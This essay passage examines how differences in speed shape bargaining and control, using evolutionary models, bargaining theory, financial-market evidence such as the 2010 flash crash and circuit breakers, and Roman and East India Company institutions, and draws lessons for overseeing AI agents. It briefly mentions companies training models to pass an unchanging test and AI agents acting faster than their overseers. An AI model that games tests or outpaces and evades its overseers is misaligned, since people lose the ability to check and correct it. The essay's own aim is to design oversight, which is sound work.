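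Speed can also affect whether a relationship stays cooperative. In *From friend to foe and back*, a 2025 model of hosts and their partners, the relative speed of evolution changes which starting points lead to cooperation and which lead to conflict, but not the states where the relationship can settle. In conflict, the Red Queen effect again favors the faster party.

### Minorities that learn too fast

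People can learn new habits without evolving, so the same mathematics might apply to human groups. The philosopher Justin Bruner proposed this in *Minority (dis)advantage in population games*. Suppose 20% of a population is green and 80% is blue, and people meet at random. A green person meets blues four-fifths of the time, but a blue person meets greens only a fifth of the time. Greens therefore learn to deal with blues much faster than blues learn to deal with greens.

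In O'Connor's example, two people divide 10 units, and each can demand 4, 5 or 6. If the demands add up to more than 10, both people do badly. Suppose failed demands earn nothing and a beginner meets each demand equally often. Asking for 4 always earns 4, while asking for 5 earns an average of 3.3 and asking for 6 an average of 2. Beginners therefore learn to ask for 4. The minority learns this first, and the majority then finds it can ask for 6. In O'Connor's simulations of two populations, the slower one was more likely to end up getting 6.

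If the possible demands are 2, 5 and 8 instead, asking for 2 earns the least on average. The faster group stops asking for it first, so speed becomes an advantage. O'Connor reports that this reversal occurs when the low demand is below 3.

Mohseni, O'Connor and Rubin (2019), in *On the Emergence of Minority Disadvantage*, tested the idea on 112 people in 14 trials, and the minority groups ended up with less. The result is suggestive, but a laboratory game leaves out the prejudice, wealth and law that shape most real inequality. *The Map/Territory Relationship in Game-Theoretic Modeling of Cultural Evolution* (2022) argues that this kind of modelling does not yet have strong support, either from the experiments or from the models' resemblance to real societies.

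In these models, a group adapts faster the more its members depend on dealing with the other group, so the Red King effect could work against people. If AI agents outnumbered people, most of a person's dealings might be with AI agents, while most of an AI agent's dealings would be with other AI agents. People would then be under more pressure to adjust and could end up as the group that learned to ask for 4, even though every AI agent could think faster than they could.

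### Who leads and who follows?

In game theory, a follower treats the leader's choice as fixed and responds to it. Damore and Gore (2011) show in *A Slowly Evolving Host Moves First in Symbiotic Interactions* that a host whose partners evolve much faster is in effect the leader, because the partners adapt fully to whatever the host does before the host changes again. Leading helps the host when the two sides cooperate and hurts it when they are in conflict.

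Two simple games show that moving first can help or hurt. In chicken, the driver who commits first wins. In matching pennies, each player shows one side of a coin, and one player wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Whoever shows a coin first always loses. A slow institution is in the same position as that player when it publishes a fixed list of banned software that attackers can read.

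Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, apply this to rules that people try to game. For example, if a bank lends on the basis of credit scores, applicants may open extra credit cards to raise theirs. They let both sides learn over time and find that who leads depends on how often each side updates its strategy. Earlier research had assumed that the rule-maker leads, because its subjects respond at once to every new rule.

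In their spam example, a filter that stays the same for months is the leader, and spammers write emails to get past it. If the filter instead retrains every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, the filter becomes the follower, even though it is the more powerful system. An email that beats the current filter is useless if the next version will block it, so spammers have to choose emails that will cause the filter to retrain in the way that favours them most.

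A fast follower is easy to steer if its responses are predictable. Zrnic and colleagues cite ride-sharing drivers who switched off their apps at once. The pricing algorithm detected a shortage and raised fares, and the drivers then switched their apps back on to earn the higher fares. An agency that automatically updated its AI rules every day might have the same problem if companies could work out what triggered each update.

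Following can still be better for both sides. In one of Zrnic and colleagues' examples, a rule-maker predicts people's outcomes from their characteristics, and people can alter those characteristics to get higher predictions. They can alter them by up to 2 units. Setting the strength of the true relationship to 1 gives these results:

| Who leads | Amount of gaming | Rule-maker's avoidable loss | Average gain from gaming |
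|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-maker | 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Subjects | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

When the rule is fixed, everybody games it as much as possible, and the rule-maker has to give less weight to characteristics that would otherwise be informative. When the rule adapts quickly, gaming beyond 1 unit lowers people's scores because the rule-maker starts to discount what it sees. People therefore game less, and the predictions become more accurate. If people can alter their characteristics by at most 1 unit, who leads makes no difference.

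These results hold only when one side updates much faster than the other and the subjects learn from experience. Zrnic and colleagues also caution that letting the subjects lead could affect people in ways the measured losses don't capture. The example suggests that an AI regulator may want to change some rules slowly and others quickly. Everyone can plan around accident liability rules that change slowly, but companies may train their models to pass a test that never changes.

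Moving first can also benefit both parties but help the follower more than the leader. Suppose two shops have no costs, and each sells 1 − p + q/2 units when it charges p and its rival charges q. If they choose prices at the same time, each charges 0.67. If one shop has to commit to its price first, it charges 0.71 and the other charges 0.68. The leader's profit rises by 0.4% and the follower's by 3.6%.

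A firm that commits to a pricing rule does much better if it can also react quickly. Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, model a firm that commits to a rule for many periods and uses software to apply it faster than its rival can change prices. If the rival charges too little, the software undercuts that price before the rival can respond. The rival therefore keeps its price high, even if it cares only about this period's profit and never agreed to collude. The firm with the software can earn more than its share of a cartel's profit.

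An AI agent can act within milliseconds on instructions that its owner changes once a year, so it can be both quick to act and slow to change. That combination is bad for people bargaining with AI, because a person who refuses to budge may be facing software that is just as unlikely to concede and can retaliate much faster.

### Does patience pay?

The games so far have left out what players lose by waiting for an agreement. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein built a well-known bargaining model around this loss. Two players divide a pie worth 1. The first proposes a split, and the second either accepts it or rejects it and makes a counteroffer in the next round. They take turns making offers until they agree, and neither gets anything before then.

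Let d1 be what one unit of pie in the next round is worth to the first player now, and let d2 be the same for the second player. A patient player has a value close to 1. Vidal's *Rubenstein Bargaining Solution* gives a short proof of what happens. Let P be the share that the first player gets when proposing. If the second player rejects, the first player will be able to propose again two rounds from now, so the second player has to offer d1P in the next round and can keep 1 − d1P. That is worth d2(1 − d1P) to the second player now. The first player offers exactly this much, so P = 1 − d2(1 − d1P), which gives

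P = (1 − d2)/(1 − d1d2)

If d1 is 0.99 and d2 is 0.95, the first player, who is more patient, gets 0.84 of the total. If the less patient player proposes first instead, the patient one still gets 0.83. If d1 and d2 are both 0.95, the player who proposes first gets 0.51 and the other gets 0.49. Going first therefore makes very little difference here compared with being more patient.

Shorter rounds alone don't make AI systems impatient, even though a day contains many more steps for them. If 0.99 and 0.95 are values per day and the players exchange offers every hour, each player loses much less per round but the same amount per day. The patient player's share therefore barely changes, from 0.840 to 0.836.

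An AI system's speed would affect the deal if the system cared about time as it experienced it. Suppose a digital mind lived a hundred times faster than a person and disliked a subjective day of waiting as much as a person dislikes a real one. With short rounds, the person would get about 99% of the pie. But an AI agent placing orders for a company has no obvious reason to discount the future this way. Its patience would depend on its instructions, and the company might be happy to let it wait for months. A human official with an election in three weeks could easily be less patient than the agent.

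Being slow to reply, by contrast, leads to a worse deal. If a person and an AI agent are equally patient, but the AI agent needs an hour to make a counteroffer after rejecting an offer and the person needs a week, then a rejection by the person delays the bargaining 168 times as long as one by the AI agent. With these delays, Rubinstein's formula gives the AI agent more than 99% of the pie, whoever proposes first, because each of its offers is close to "take it or leave it".

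Real people don't bargain exactly as the model predicts. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model*, which gave players different levels of patience, found that learning and fairness also affected the results. The researchers had to include a tendency to refuse unfair offers to explain how far people's offers departed from the model. Such a refusal is a mistake in the model, but a person known to refuse anything below 40% may well be offered 40%.

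### Being able to refuse

Slowness gives a party bargaining power only if the other side loses something by failing to adjust. Frean and Abraham (2004), in *Adaptation and enslavement in endosymbiont-host associations*, show this in a model of hosts and the microbes that live inside them. Each side can help the other but gives something up to do so, and each does better by receiving help than by giving it. The microbes evolve much faster than the hosts.

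Suppose full help costs the giver 1 and is worth 4 to the receiver. If both sides help fully, each gains 3. But a host can do better by giving a microbe nothing when it doesn't help and slightly over a quarter of full help when it helps fully. The microbe then receives slightly more than its cost of 1, so it keeps helping. The host gains about 3.75 and the microbe almost nothing. Frean and Abraham call the host a "miser" and the microbe its slave.

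In a simulation of 100 hosts with 25 microbes each, the microbes' average payoff stayed below a tenth of the hosts' after about 20 host generations. Some real partnerships look similar. Many of the bacteria that supply nitrogen to peas and beans hardly reproduce inside the plant's roots, although they live well in soil. *The Evolution of Extortion* (2012) reports a related result for repeated games between two populations, where the population that evolves more slowly can develop strategies that extort the other.

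The hosts got this result because they could withhold help from individual microbes. When Frean and Abraham made the hosts give the same amount whatever the microbes did, both sides soon stopped helping. The same happened when hosts responded only to their microbes' average behaviour, because a single microbe that stopped helping hardly changed the average. The hosts evolved just as slowly in both cases, but their slowness no longer led the microbes to cooperate.

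An AI regulator needs the same two abilities. Its licence conditions can stay the same for years, so that companies adapt to them, but it has to be able to quickly suspend the licence of any company that breaks them. A regulator that can only publish an annual report on the industry is like the host that responds to the average. The threat of suspension also has to be believable. If hospitals can't run for a day without a company's AI model, the company knows that the regulator will hesitate to switch the model off.

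Which side benefits from a delay also depends on whether the company can sell its new AI model in the meantime. If it needs approval first, a slow review costs it money and gives it a reason to accept the regulator's conditions, and a review that takes two years is effectively a refusal. If the company can sell the model until the regulator objects, the delay works in its favor, because a two-year review allows two years of sales.

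Frean and Abraham note that their simulated microbes can't leave, and that the ability to leave would limit how hard a host can bargain. They compare microbes that could leave to employees who can look for another job, at some risk. An AI company that can move to another country is in a similar position, so a government that offered it almost nothing might lose it. People can also leave a particular AI system as long as they can manage without it, and each skill they give up makes leaving harder.

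## What happened when machines became faster than people in financial markets?

People have traded alongside faster software for more than twenty years, so financial markets provide plenty of evidence about what happens when some traders act faster than others. They provide less evidence about the effects of software that changes quickly, because most of the programs described here followed rules their designers had fixed in advance. Some of the evidence comes from laboratory markets, where researchers could set the programs' speed, and the rest comes from real exchanges, where the failures were larger.

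### People and programs in one market

Most stock exchanges run a continuous double auction. Buyers post the prices they would pay, sellers post the prices they would accept, and a trade happens as soon as someone accepts a posted price. In a laboratory version, the experimenters tell each buyer what a unit is worth and each seller what it costs. A buyer who pays 100 for a unit worth 120 earns 20. The market's efficiency is the share of the possible earnings that traders make.

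*Modelling complex financial markets using real-time human-agent trading experiments* (Cartlidge and Cliff, 2018) describes markets at the University of Bristol in which six people traded with six programs. Each person was matched with a program that had the same role and the same orders to fill. After each action, a program paused for between a tenth of a second and ten seconds, unless a trade or a new order ended the pause early. Traders couldn't tell who they were trading with, so about half of all trades should have been between a person and a program.

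When the programs paused for one second or ten, the mix of trades between people and programs was close to what chance would produce. When they paused for a tenth of a second, which is faster than a person can react, programs traded mostly with programs and people mostly with people. Cartlidge and Cliff present this as tentative evidence of a "robot phase transition", in which a mixed market splits into two. In their data, the split grew gradually as the programs sped up.

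Their results on efficiency are less consistent. They ran seven usable experiments in 2011 and 23 in 2012, and the table compares the fastest and slowest programs in each year.

| Year | Programs' sleep | People's efficiency | Programs' efficiency | Whole market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 0.1 seconds | 90.6% | 96.6% | 93.6% |
| 2011 | 10 seconds | 96.3% | 95.7% | 96.0% |
| 2012 | 0.1 seconds | 97.5% | 99.2% | 98.4% |
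| 2012 | 10 seconds | 98.1% | 98.5% | 98.3% |

In the 2011 experiments, fast programs appeared to hurt people and the market as a whole. Cartlidge and Cliff later traced this mainly to a bug that made the programs accept the best available price whenever the gap between the best buying and selling prices was under 15%, an unrealistically wide limit. They cut the limit to 1% for the 2012 experiments, and speed no longer made a significant difference to efficiency. Their abstract still lists lower efficiency among the main results, but the larger 2012 set of experiments doesn't support it.

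The bug hurt people only when the programs were fast. When a fast program accepted a bad price, another program was usually on the other side of the trade, so the programs as a group lost little, but people had to trade at prices the mistakes had distorted. Something similar happened in a 2016 pilot study in Ningbo, China, in which programs could make offers at a loss. Prices settled at the level theory predicts when the programs acted every ten seconds, but did not settle when they acted every tenth of a second. Seven experiments and a pilot are limited evidence, but they suggest that people can dampen a program's errors by trading with it at their own pace, and that they lose this influence when programs trade mainly with each other.

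A much larger experiment, with 746 students at Wuhan University, found a split between people and programs at a slower speed. Its fast programs acted about once a second and its slow ones about once every five seconds. In markets with three people and three programs on each side, about 35% of trades were between people and programs when the programs were fast, compared with 48% when they were slow. Every trader in the Wuhan experiment received a full set of orders at the start of each trading period, and the fast programs traded with each other first. In Bristol, new orders kept arriving every few seconds, which probably gave people more chances to trade. If so, how fast programs must be before people are left out depends on how the market distributes orders as well as on human reaction times.

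Efficiency in the Wuhan markets stayed above 98% at both speeds. A market can therefore separate people from programs and still produce almost all the possible gains. An overseer who watched only total gains would miss the separation.

### The speed trap

The Wuhan researchers also ran markets with people on one side and programs on the other. The table shows what share of the possible gains a side captured when it faced six people.

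| Side | People | Slow programs | Fast programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six sellers | 49% | 43% | 14% |
| Six buyers | 50% | 53% | 17% |

Fast programs did worst both as buyers and as sellers. When a single human seller faced six fast programs, the person took 97% of the gains. A single seller has the most bargaining power of anyone in these markets, yet when that seller was a fast program, human buyers took about 65% of the gains. A slow program in the same position kept 86%.

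The researchers call this a speed trap. Each program starts with a profit margin and cuts it when a better price seems necessary to trade. Six fast sellers can undercut each other several times before a person has decided whether to buy, so the person gets a lower price without anyone having to bargain for it. Over eight trading periods, the fast programs recovered slightly, but not nearly enough to catch up.

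The programs differed in more than speed, because the fast ones adjusted their prices after seeing other traders' offers fail, while the slow ones ignored failed offers. This may explain part of the trap, since a program that concedes whenever an offer fails will concede often. In simulations without people, a slow program that was the only seller got an average price of 345, compared with 307 for a fast one. But the slow program left some units unsold and earned slightly less overall.

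The trap resembles the Red King effect, in which the side that adapts faster gives way first. It is compatible with Rubinstein's bargaining model, where replying slowly leads to a worse deal, because Rubinstein's players hold out for everything their position can get them. The Wuhan programs followed a simple rule from 1997 and did not take their position into account. An AI agent instructed to wait for a good price could be fast and still avoid the trap.

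### Who keeps the gains?

Programs couldn't add much in Wuhan because people trading alone already captured nearly all the gains. *Algorithmic Trading, Price Efficiency and Welfare* (Corgnet, DeSantis and Siemroth, 2023) tested a harder market, in which people alone captured only 35% of the gains. During trading, a public announcement revealed whether the asset was worth a lot or a little. One of two programs then replaced one large human trader.

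A limit-order program posts offers and waits for others to accept them. With this program in the market, traders realised 60% of the possible gains, but the program kept almost all the increase and the average person was no better off. A market-order program, which accepts offers that others have posted, had no significant effect on total gains but lowered people's profits. When news made people's old offers too generous, the program accepted them before their owners could withdraw them, a practice traders call sniping.

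The market-order program earned 49% more than the limit-order one. A firm choosing between them on profit alone would therefore pick the program that took money from people without enlarging the total. Both programs improved the measures regulators usually have, making prices more accurate and less volatile. Corgnet and colleagues could see the harm because they had assigned the values themselves and could add up everyone's earnings. On a real exchange, nobody knows what a share is worth to each investor.

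Some of the effects on people were good. When only people traded, the typical trader with a high score on a reasoning test earned 15% more than one with a low score. Adding trading programs narrowed this gap to 6% and raised low scorers' earnings.

### Twenty minutes in May 2010

On 6 May 2010 American share prices, already down more than 4% that day, fell another 5–6% in a few minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, by the staffs of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures.

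At 2:32 that afternoon a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Investors were already nervous about Greek debt, and standing buy orders for E-minis had fallen by more than half since the morning. The company used a program that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took about twenty minutes. An earlier sale of the same number of contracts, done partly by hand and partly with programs that took price and time into account, had taken the company more than five hours.

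The rule would have made sense if high volume meant that many investors wanted to buy. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs often buy and sell again within seconds, bought the first contracts. They rarely hold more than a few thousand, so they soon began to sell, largely to each other. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. The fund company's program sold faster as volume rose, and the price kept falling.

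At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, explains that traders could still submit and cancel orders during the pause, and that the exchange reopened with the same kind of auction it holds every morning. Prices steadied and began to rise.

The fund company's program had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause. It sold the remaining 40,000 in the six minutes after the pause, more than twice as fast as before, while the price rose. This is good evidence that the collapse came from a temporary absence of buyers, and that a few seconds were enough for some of them to come back. Nobody can say whether the price would have started rising without the pause.

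Individual shares fared worse, partly because of other safeguards. Many trading firms had set their programs to stop if prices moved too far, so that staff could check for bad data or some disaster they hadn't heard about. Stopping protected each firm, but with so many firms doing it, many of the buyers were gone while orders to sell kept arriving. Some staff tried to trade by hand but couldn't keep up with almost ten times the usual volume. A few shares sold for a penny because the only remaining offers to buy were placeholders, which dealers had posted because a rule required them to always quote a price. The Chicago exchange's pause didn't create this imbalance because it stopped buyers and sellers together.

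After the market closed, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades. They cancelled only trades at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40, so someone who had sold at 55% below the earlier price was left with the loss.

Kirilenko and colleagues examined E-mini trades by account for that day and the three days before. High-frequency traders behaved during the crash much as they had on the previous days. Together with slower intermediaries, they never held more than 6,000 contracts, while the sale was for 75,000. The market could fail without their programs malfunctioning, because a limit on holdings that was harmless on ordinary days left them unable to absorb an unusually large sale.

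The official account leaves out Navinder Sarao, a London trader whom American prosecutors charged in 2015 with using a program to place large sell orders that day and cancel them before anyone could accept. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016, but researchers still disagree about how much the fake orders contributed.

### Crashes too short to see

The 2010 crash lasted long enough for people to watch it. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012) identifies 18,520 shorter price moves in American shares from 2006 to 2011, which is more than ten per trading day across the market. In each, a price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction, by more than 0.8% in total, within 1.5 seconds.

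Johnson and colleagues found that the pattern of crash sizes changed at a duration of about 650 milliseconds, and the pattern of upward spike sizes changed at about 950 milliseconds. For comparison, a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to notice that the king is in checkmate. The researchers interpret the change as a shift from a market of people and machines to one of machines alone.

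One proposed explanation for the large price swings is crowding, in which many trading programs use the same strategy. A program that has to act in milliseconds can use only a little recent information, which limits the number of strategies available to it. In the model, traders who look at the last m price movements have 2^(m+1) distinct strategies. If m is 3, there are 16 strategies, so among 160 traders about ten share each one and tend to buy or sell together. When strategies outnumber traders, most orders cancel out and the size of price swings grows with the square root of the number of traders. When traders crowd together, the swings grow in proportion to the number of traders, so quadrupling the traders makes the swings four times as large instead of twice as large.

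Later work points to a simpler cause. *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2018) found that a single order produced the largest part of the price change in at least 60% of events. One big order can do that when few offers are waiting, even if no trading program reacts to another.

Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, reached a similar conclusion from 100 heavily traded American shares in each of two years. They found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021, though 444 of the 2021 events occurred in American Airlines shares on a single day, during a buying frenzy. The gap between buying and selling prices widened before events began, and the largest jumps tended to follow small amounts of trading. Many events came just after the main session opened or closed, when traders cancel many offers. They conclude that a brief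 shortage of offers, which traders call low liquidity, is the most important cause, whether people or programs are trading, but they don't rule out others.

I find the liquidity explanation more convincing for most of these events, because it accounts for when they happen and Johnson's model doesn't. Both could be partly true, since crowded programs might all withdraw their offers at once. The cause matters for policy. More varied programs would help if crowding were the main cause, but if it is a shortage of offers, a rule that discouraged fast firms from posting offers could make sudden jumps more common.

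### Stopping everyone at once

A circuit breaker halts trading automatically when prices cross a set limit. American exchanges adopted market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rule, a fall of 7% in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close normally stops share trading for fifteen minutes. A fall of 13% stops it again, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The 2010 crash didn't reach the limits in force at the time.

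The SEC therefore added a rule for individual shares within weeks. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that the rule paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. The pause came only after a trade at a bad price, and one mistyped order could trigger it. In 2013 exchanges began replacing this rule with price bands. For most large companies, the band extends 5% above and below the average price of the previous five minutes, and it is wider near the close. Exchanges reject trades outside the band. If the market stays at the edge of the band for fifteen seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. The SEC made the bands permanent in 2019 and the current market-wide circuit breakers permanent in 2022.

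The five-second pause in Chicago remains some of the best evidence for these rules. The SEC–CFTC report concluded that a pause allows time for traders to reconsider and "for algorithms to reset their parameters". The market-wide circuit breakers had their largest test in March 2020, when pandemic news triggered them four times in eight trading days. Trading resumed each time, and an industry working group judged that they had worked as intended. The S&P 500 still fell 12% on one of those days. A circuit breaker can stop a fall that feeds on itself, but investors with good reason to sell will still sell when trading resumes.

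Circuit breakers have also made sell-offs worse. On 4 January 2016, China introduced one that halted trading for fifteen minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. It closed the market that day and again on 7 January, within half an hour of the opening, and regulators suspended it that night. Investors who expected the market to close had a reason to sell before it did, and after the first halt, a further fall of only two percentage points would close it.

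Price bands can fail when many related shares stop trading at different times. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges halted trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. Some of the funds held baskets of shares, and dealers couldn't work out what a fund was worth while some of its shares were halted. Every exchange relied on the same published bands, so an error in the system that publishes them affected all the exchanges in June 2024. It led to halts in dozens of shares, and Berkshire Hathaway's most expensive shares briefly appeared to have lost more than 99% of their value. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled the mistaken trades.

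### A delay of 350 microseconds

Circuit breakers deal with sudden collapses but do nothing about sniping, which goes on all day in calm markets. The exchange IEX tried to prevent sniping with a speed bump. Orders travel through a 38-mile coil of optical fibre before they reach the exchange, which delays them by 350 millionths of a second.

IEX exempts itself from the delay. If the delay applied equally to everything, it would achieve very little, because the fastest trader would still arrive first. Many investors on IEX place pegged orders, whose prices the exchange adjusts to follow the best prices elsewhere. When those prices change, IEX receives the new prices without the added delay and updates the pegged orders while a sniper's order is still in the coil. This works as long as IEX is less than 350 microseconds slower than the sniper.

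The SEC approved IEX as an exchange in 2016, despite critics' warnings that its deliberate delay would make prices across the market less reliable. A 2018 study by the economist Edwin Hu, then at the SEC, found no such harm and some reduction in trading costs. Ordinary fixed-price offers were still vulnerable to price changes, because an investor's instruction to cancel was delayed too. In 2020 IEX added a type of order that automatically adjusts its price to avoid a bad trade when the exchange's software predicts a price change. The trading firm Citadel Securities challenged the SEC's approval of this order type, but a federal appeals court upheld it in 2022.

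Other speed bumps have a weaker record, and their effects depend heavily on whom they exempt. In 2015 Canada's Alpha exchange delayed most orders by one to three milliseconds but exempted certain orders that only posted offers. The exemption may have helped fast firms by letting them cancel their offers before slower investors' orders arrived. One group of researchers found that the change raised trading costs across the Canadian market, while another found no market-wide harm. In 2020 the SEC rejected a plan by the exchange operator Cboe to delay only traders who accept offers. NYSE American, a smaller exchange, copied IEX's 350-microsecond delay in 2017 and dropped it two years later.

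### Trading in batches

The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim argued in 2015 that sniping results from trading in continuous time, and that faster technology will never eliminate it. They studied brief moments when the prices of the E-mini and a fund tracking the same index didn't match. As firms spent heavily to be first, the median length of these opportunities fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit from a typical one hardly changed.

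In their model, N equally fast firms watch a share. One has posted an offer, and the others want to accept it if news makes its price out of date. When such news arrives, all of them send a message at the same moment, the first firm to cancel and the others to accept. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so the cancellation has only a 1/N chance of being first. With six firms, the one that posted the offer loses five times out of six. It covers these losses by widening the gap between its buying and selling prices for everybody. If every firm doubles its speed, the odds stay the same.

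Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed that exchanges collect orders and hold an auction at short intervals, such as every tenth of a second. All orders in a batch count as simultaneous, and everybody who trades in that batch gets the same price. With an interval of a tenth of a second, a firm that is ten microseconds faster than its rivals gains an advantage only from news that arrives in the last ten microseconds, or one ten-thousandth of the interval. Even then, if several firms want the same stale offer, they have to outbid each other, which moves the price toward its new value and benefits the firm that posted the offer.

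The cost of sniping is hard to measure because ordinary market data record only the winner of each race. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used messages from the London Stock Exchange that include failed attempts. It found about one race per minute for each share in the FTSE 100, an index of large British companies. Races most often lasted between five and ten millionths of a second, and they made up about 20% of trading volume. Six firms accounted for over 80% of both wins and losses.

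"Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading 'Arms Race'" estimates that races between high-frequency traders act as a tax of about 0.5 basis points on trading, or $5 on a trade of $100,000. Few investors would notice that, but it adds up to around $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. The paper also estimates that a market design that ended the races would cut the cost of liquidity by about 17%, though it did not study an exchange that had adopted one.

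There is little direct evidence on what happens when a market switches from continuous trading to batch auctions. Corgnet and colleagues cite a laboratory study by Aldrich and López Vargas in which batch auctions improved both liquidity and the accuracy of prices when programs were trading. For years, Taiwan's stock exchange held auctions every five seconds, but it replaced them with continuous trading in March 2020. Cboe runs periodic auctions in Europe and the United States alongside its continuous markets, and investors can choose between them. Budish and other colleagues have since argued that exchanges have little reason to change, because they earn much of their income by selling fast data and connections and would lose those customers if a new design made speed worthless.

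Batch auctions and speed bumps offer little protection against a crash. The E-mini's final plunge on 6 May 2010 took fifteen seconds, long enough for 150 auctions held a tenth of a second apart, and the fund company's program could have kept selling in every one. Price bands do not prevent sniping, because the profit from a single race is usually about half the smallest price step. An exchange that wanted to address both problems would need both kinds of rule.

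### Which lessons carry over to AI?

Exchanges could cancel 20,000 trades in 2010 partly because settlement is much slower than trading. Two programs can agree on a price in microseconds, but in 2010 the shares and money changed hands three working days later (one day in the United States since 2024). Until then, a trade is an entry in a record, which the exchange can delete. Many things an AI agent can do have no such delay. If an agent publishes a patient's medical history or gives an attacker a password, deleting an entry can't undo it.

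Even in markets, exchanges cancel only some mistaken trades. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty software that made four million trades in 154 stocks in 45 minutes and lost $440 million, according to Cartlidge and Cliff. Exchanges cancelled trades in only the six stocks whose prices had moved furthest, because other traders had dealt with Knight in good faith. Knight's staff took most of an hour to find the fault, even though they knew exactly what the program was meant to do and the firm owned the machines it ran on. According to the SEC, they first removed the new code from the servers where it was working properly, which made the losses worse.

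A halt also requires someone able to impose it on everyone. Every E-mini order passes through one exchange in Chicago, so one rule there could stop them all. American shares trade on many exchanges, so the price bands need a common system. AI agents work through thousands of companies' websites, email accounts and payment systems, and nobody controls a point that they all pass through. A bank or a hospital could still limit the agents that use its own systems. But if many institutions set limits separately, they might repeat what happened in May 2010, when each firm's safe choice left fewer buyers for everyone else.

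Trading programs are also unusually easy to supervise. Their goal is profit, measured in a single currency, and an exchange can detect a 5% price move within milliseconds. An AI agent that handles insurance claims might gradually become less fair to people who write poorly, without any number crossing a limit. A circuit breaker could stop that agent when complaints or reversed decisions rise, but those arrive weeks after the unfair decisions.

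Settlement may be the easiest feature to copy. A company could let an AI agent prepare payments, deletions and public statements at full speed, but hold the large or irreversible ones for a day before they take effect. Someone would have to review them during that day, and if the agent prepared thousands, the reviewer would need software to pick out the few worth checking.

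## How did earlier institutions tie quick actors to slow ones?

Holding an AI agent's payments for a day would let the agent work at full speed while leaving the final decision to a slower person. People have made similar arrangements for more than two thousand years, usually because an army, a price or an aircraft moved faster than the people responsible for it could meet and decide. The table lists five that historians or investigators have studied closely.

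| Arrangement | Quick actor | Slow actor | Rule that joined them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman dictatorship, 501–202 BC | The dictator | Senate, assemblies and annual officials | Overall command for one task, traditionally for up to six months |
| English East India Company | Agents in India | Directors and Parliament in London | Standing orders, written records and later penalties |
| US War Powers Resolution, since 1973 | The president | Congress | Report within 48 hours, stop after 60 days without approval |
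| Independent central bank | Officials who set interest rates | The legislature | Free choice of rates in pursuit of a fixed goal |
| Collision avoidance in aircraft | Onboard computers and pilots | Air traffic controllers | The computer's advice overrides the controller's in the last seconds |

### A Roman emergency office

In the Roman Republic, two consuls shared the highest office for a year, and other elected officials ran the courts and the treasury with little supervision from the consuls. In an emergency, the Senate could advise the consuls to appoint a dictator. One consul then named someone other than himself to take overall command for a stated task, such as fighting a war, holding an election or ending a revolt.

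*The Roman Dictatorship* (Devereaux, 2022) counts about 85 dictatorships between 501 and 202 BC. None of the dictators seized the state or led a major insurrection, and Devereaux argues they lacked the means. The other officials stayed in their posts and didn't have to cooperate with a dictator who overstayed. A dictator couldn't make laws without an assembly's vote and had no authority over the tribunes, officials who protected ordinary citizens. The soldiers were citizens serving under a temporary commander, so a dictator who wanted to seize power would have had to persuade Roman voters to abolish their own assemblies.

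Dictators also improved their reputations by leaving early. Cincinnatus gave up the office after fifteen days in 458 BC and became a Roman model of public spirit. Devereaux thinks the short term encouraged early resignation, because a dictator who stayed on would have given up a good reputation for only a few more weeks of power.

Historians disagree about the six-month limit. Devereaux treats it as firm, but in *Dictator* (2021) Mark Wilson doubts that any such rule lasted beyond the earliest dictators, according to a review in the *Bryn Mawr Classical Review* (2022). Some dictators served longer, and Wilson argues that custom required them to resign when the task was done. Only one of the 66 dictators for whom there is evidence tried to stay beyond his mandate. On Wilson's account, the office depended more on a shared understanding of the dictator's task than on a fixed term.

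The Romans stopped appointing dictators after 202 BC. Their wars had moved far from Rome, and they could send as many extra commanders as they needed. The general Sulla revived the title about 120 years later, after capturing Rome with an army. Under threat of violence, an assembly passed a law that made him dictator with no time limit. He could make laws alone, and the tribunes had no power over him. He eventually resigned. Julius Caesar took similar powers in 49 BC and became dictator for life in February 44 BC, a month before his assassination. Mark Antony then had the office abolished.

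Devereaux regards the dictatorship of Sulla and Caesar as a new office with an old name, and attributes the Republic's failure to longer military commands. Sulla's army had served under him for more than five years by the second march on Rome, and Caesar had commanded in Gaul from 58 to 50 BC. Both men turned their armies on Rome before becoming dictator. The earlier dictators' six-month limit had been useful because a general needed years to make an army personally loyal. A six-month limit on an AI system would offer less protection if a hospital could come to depend on the system in three months.

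### Governing Bengal by letter

In the eighteenth century, a letter from London took about six months to reach Calcutta. The directors of the East India Company waited a year or more for an answer to any question, while their agents had to buy cloth, lend money and deal with local rulers every day. The directors sent general instructions and appointed a council in each main settlement. The councils recorded their discussions and sent copies home with their accounts so that the directors could check their decisions, though by then it was far too late to change them.

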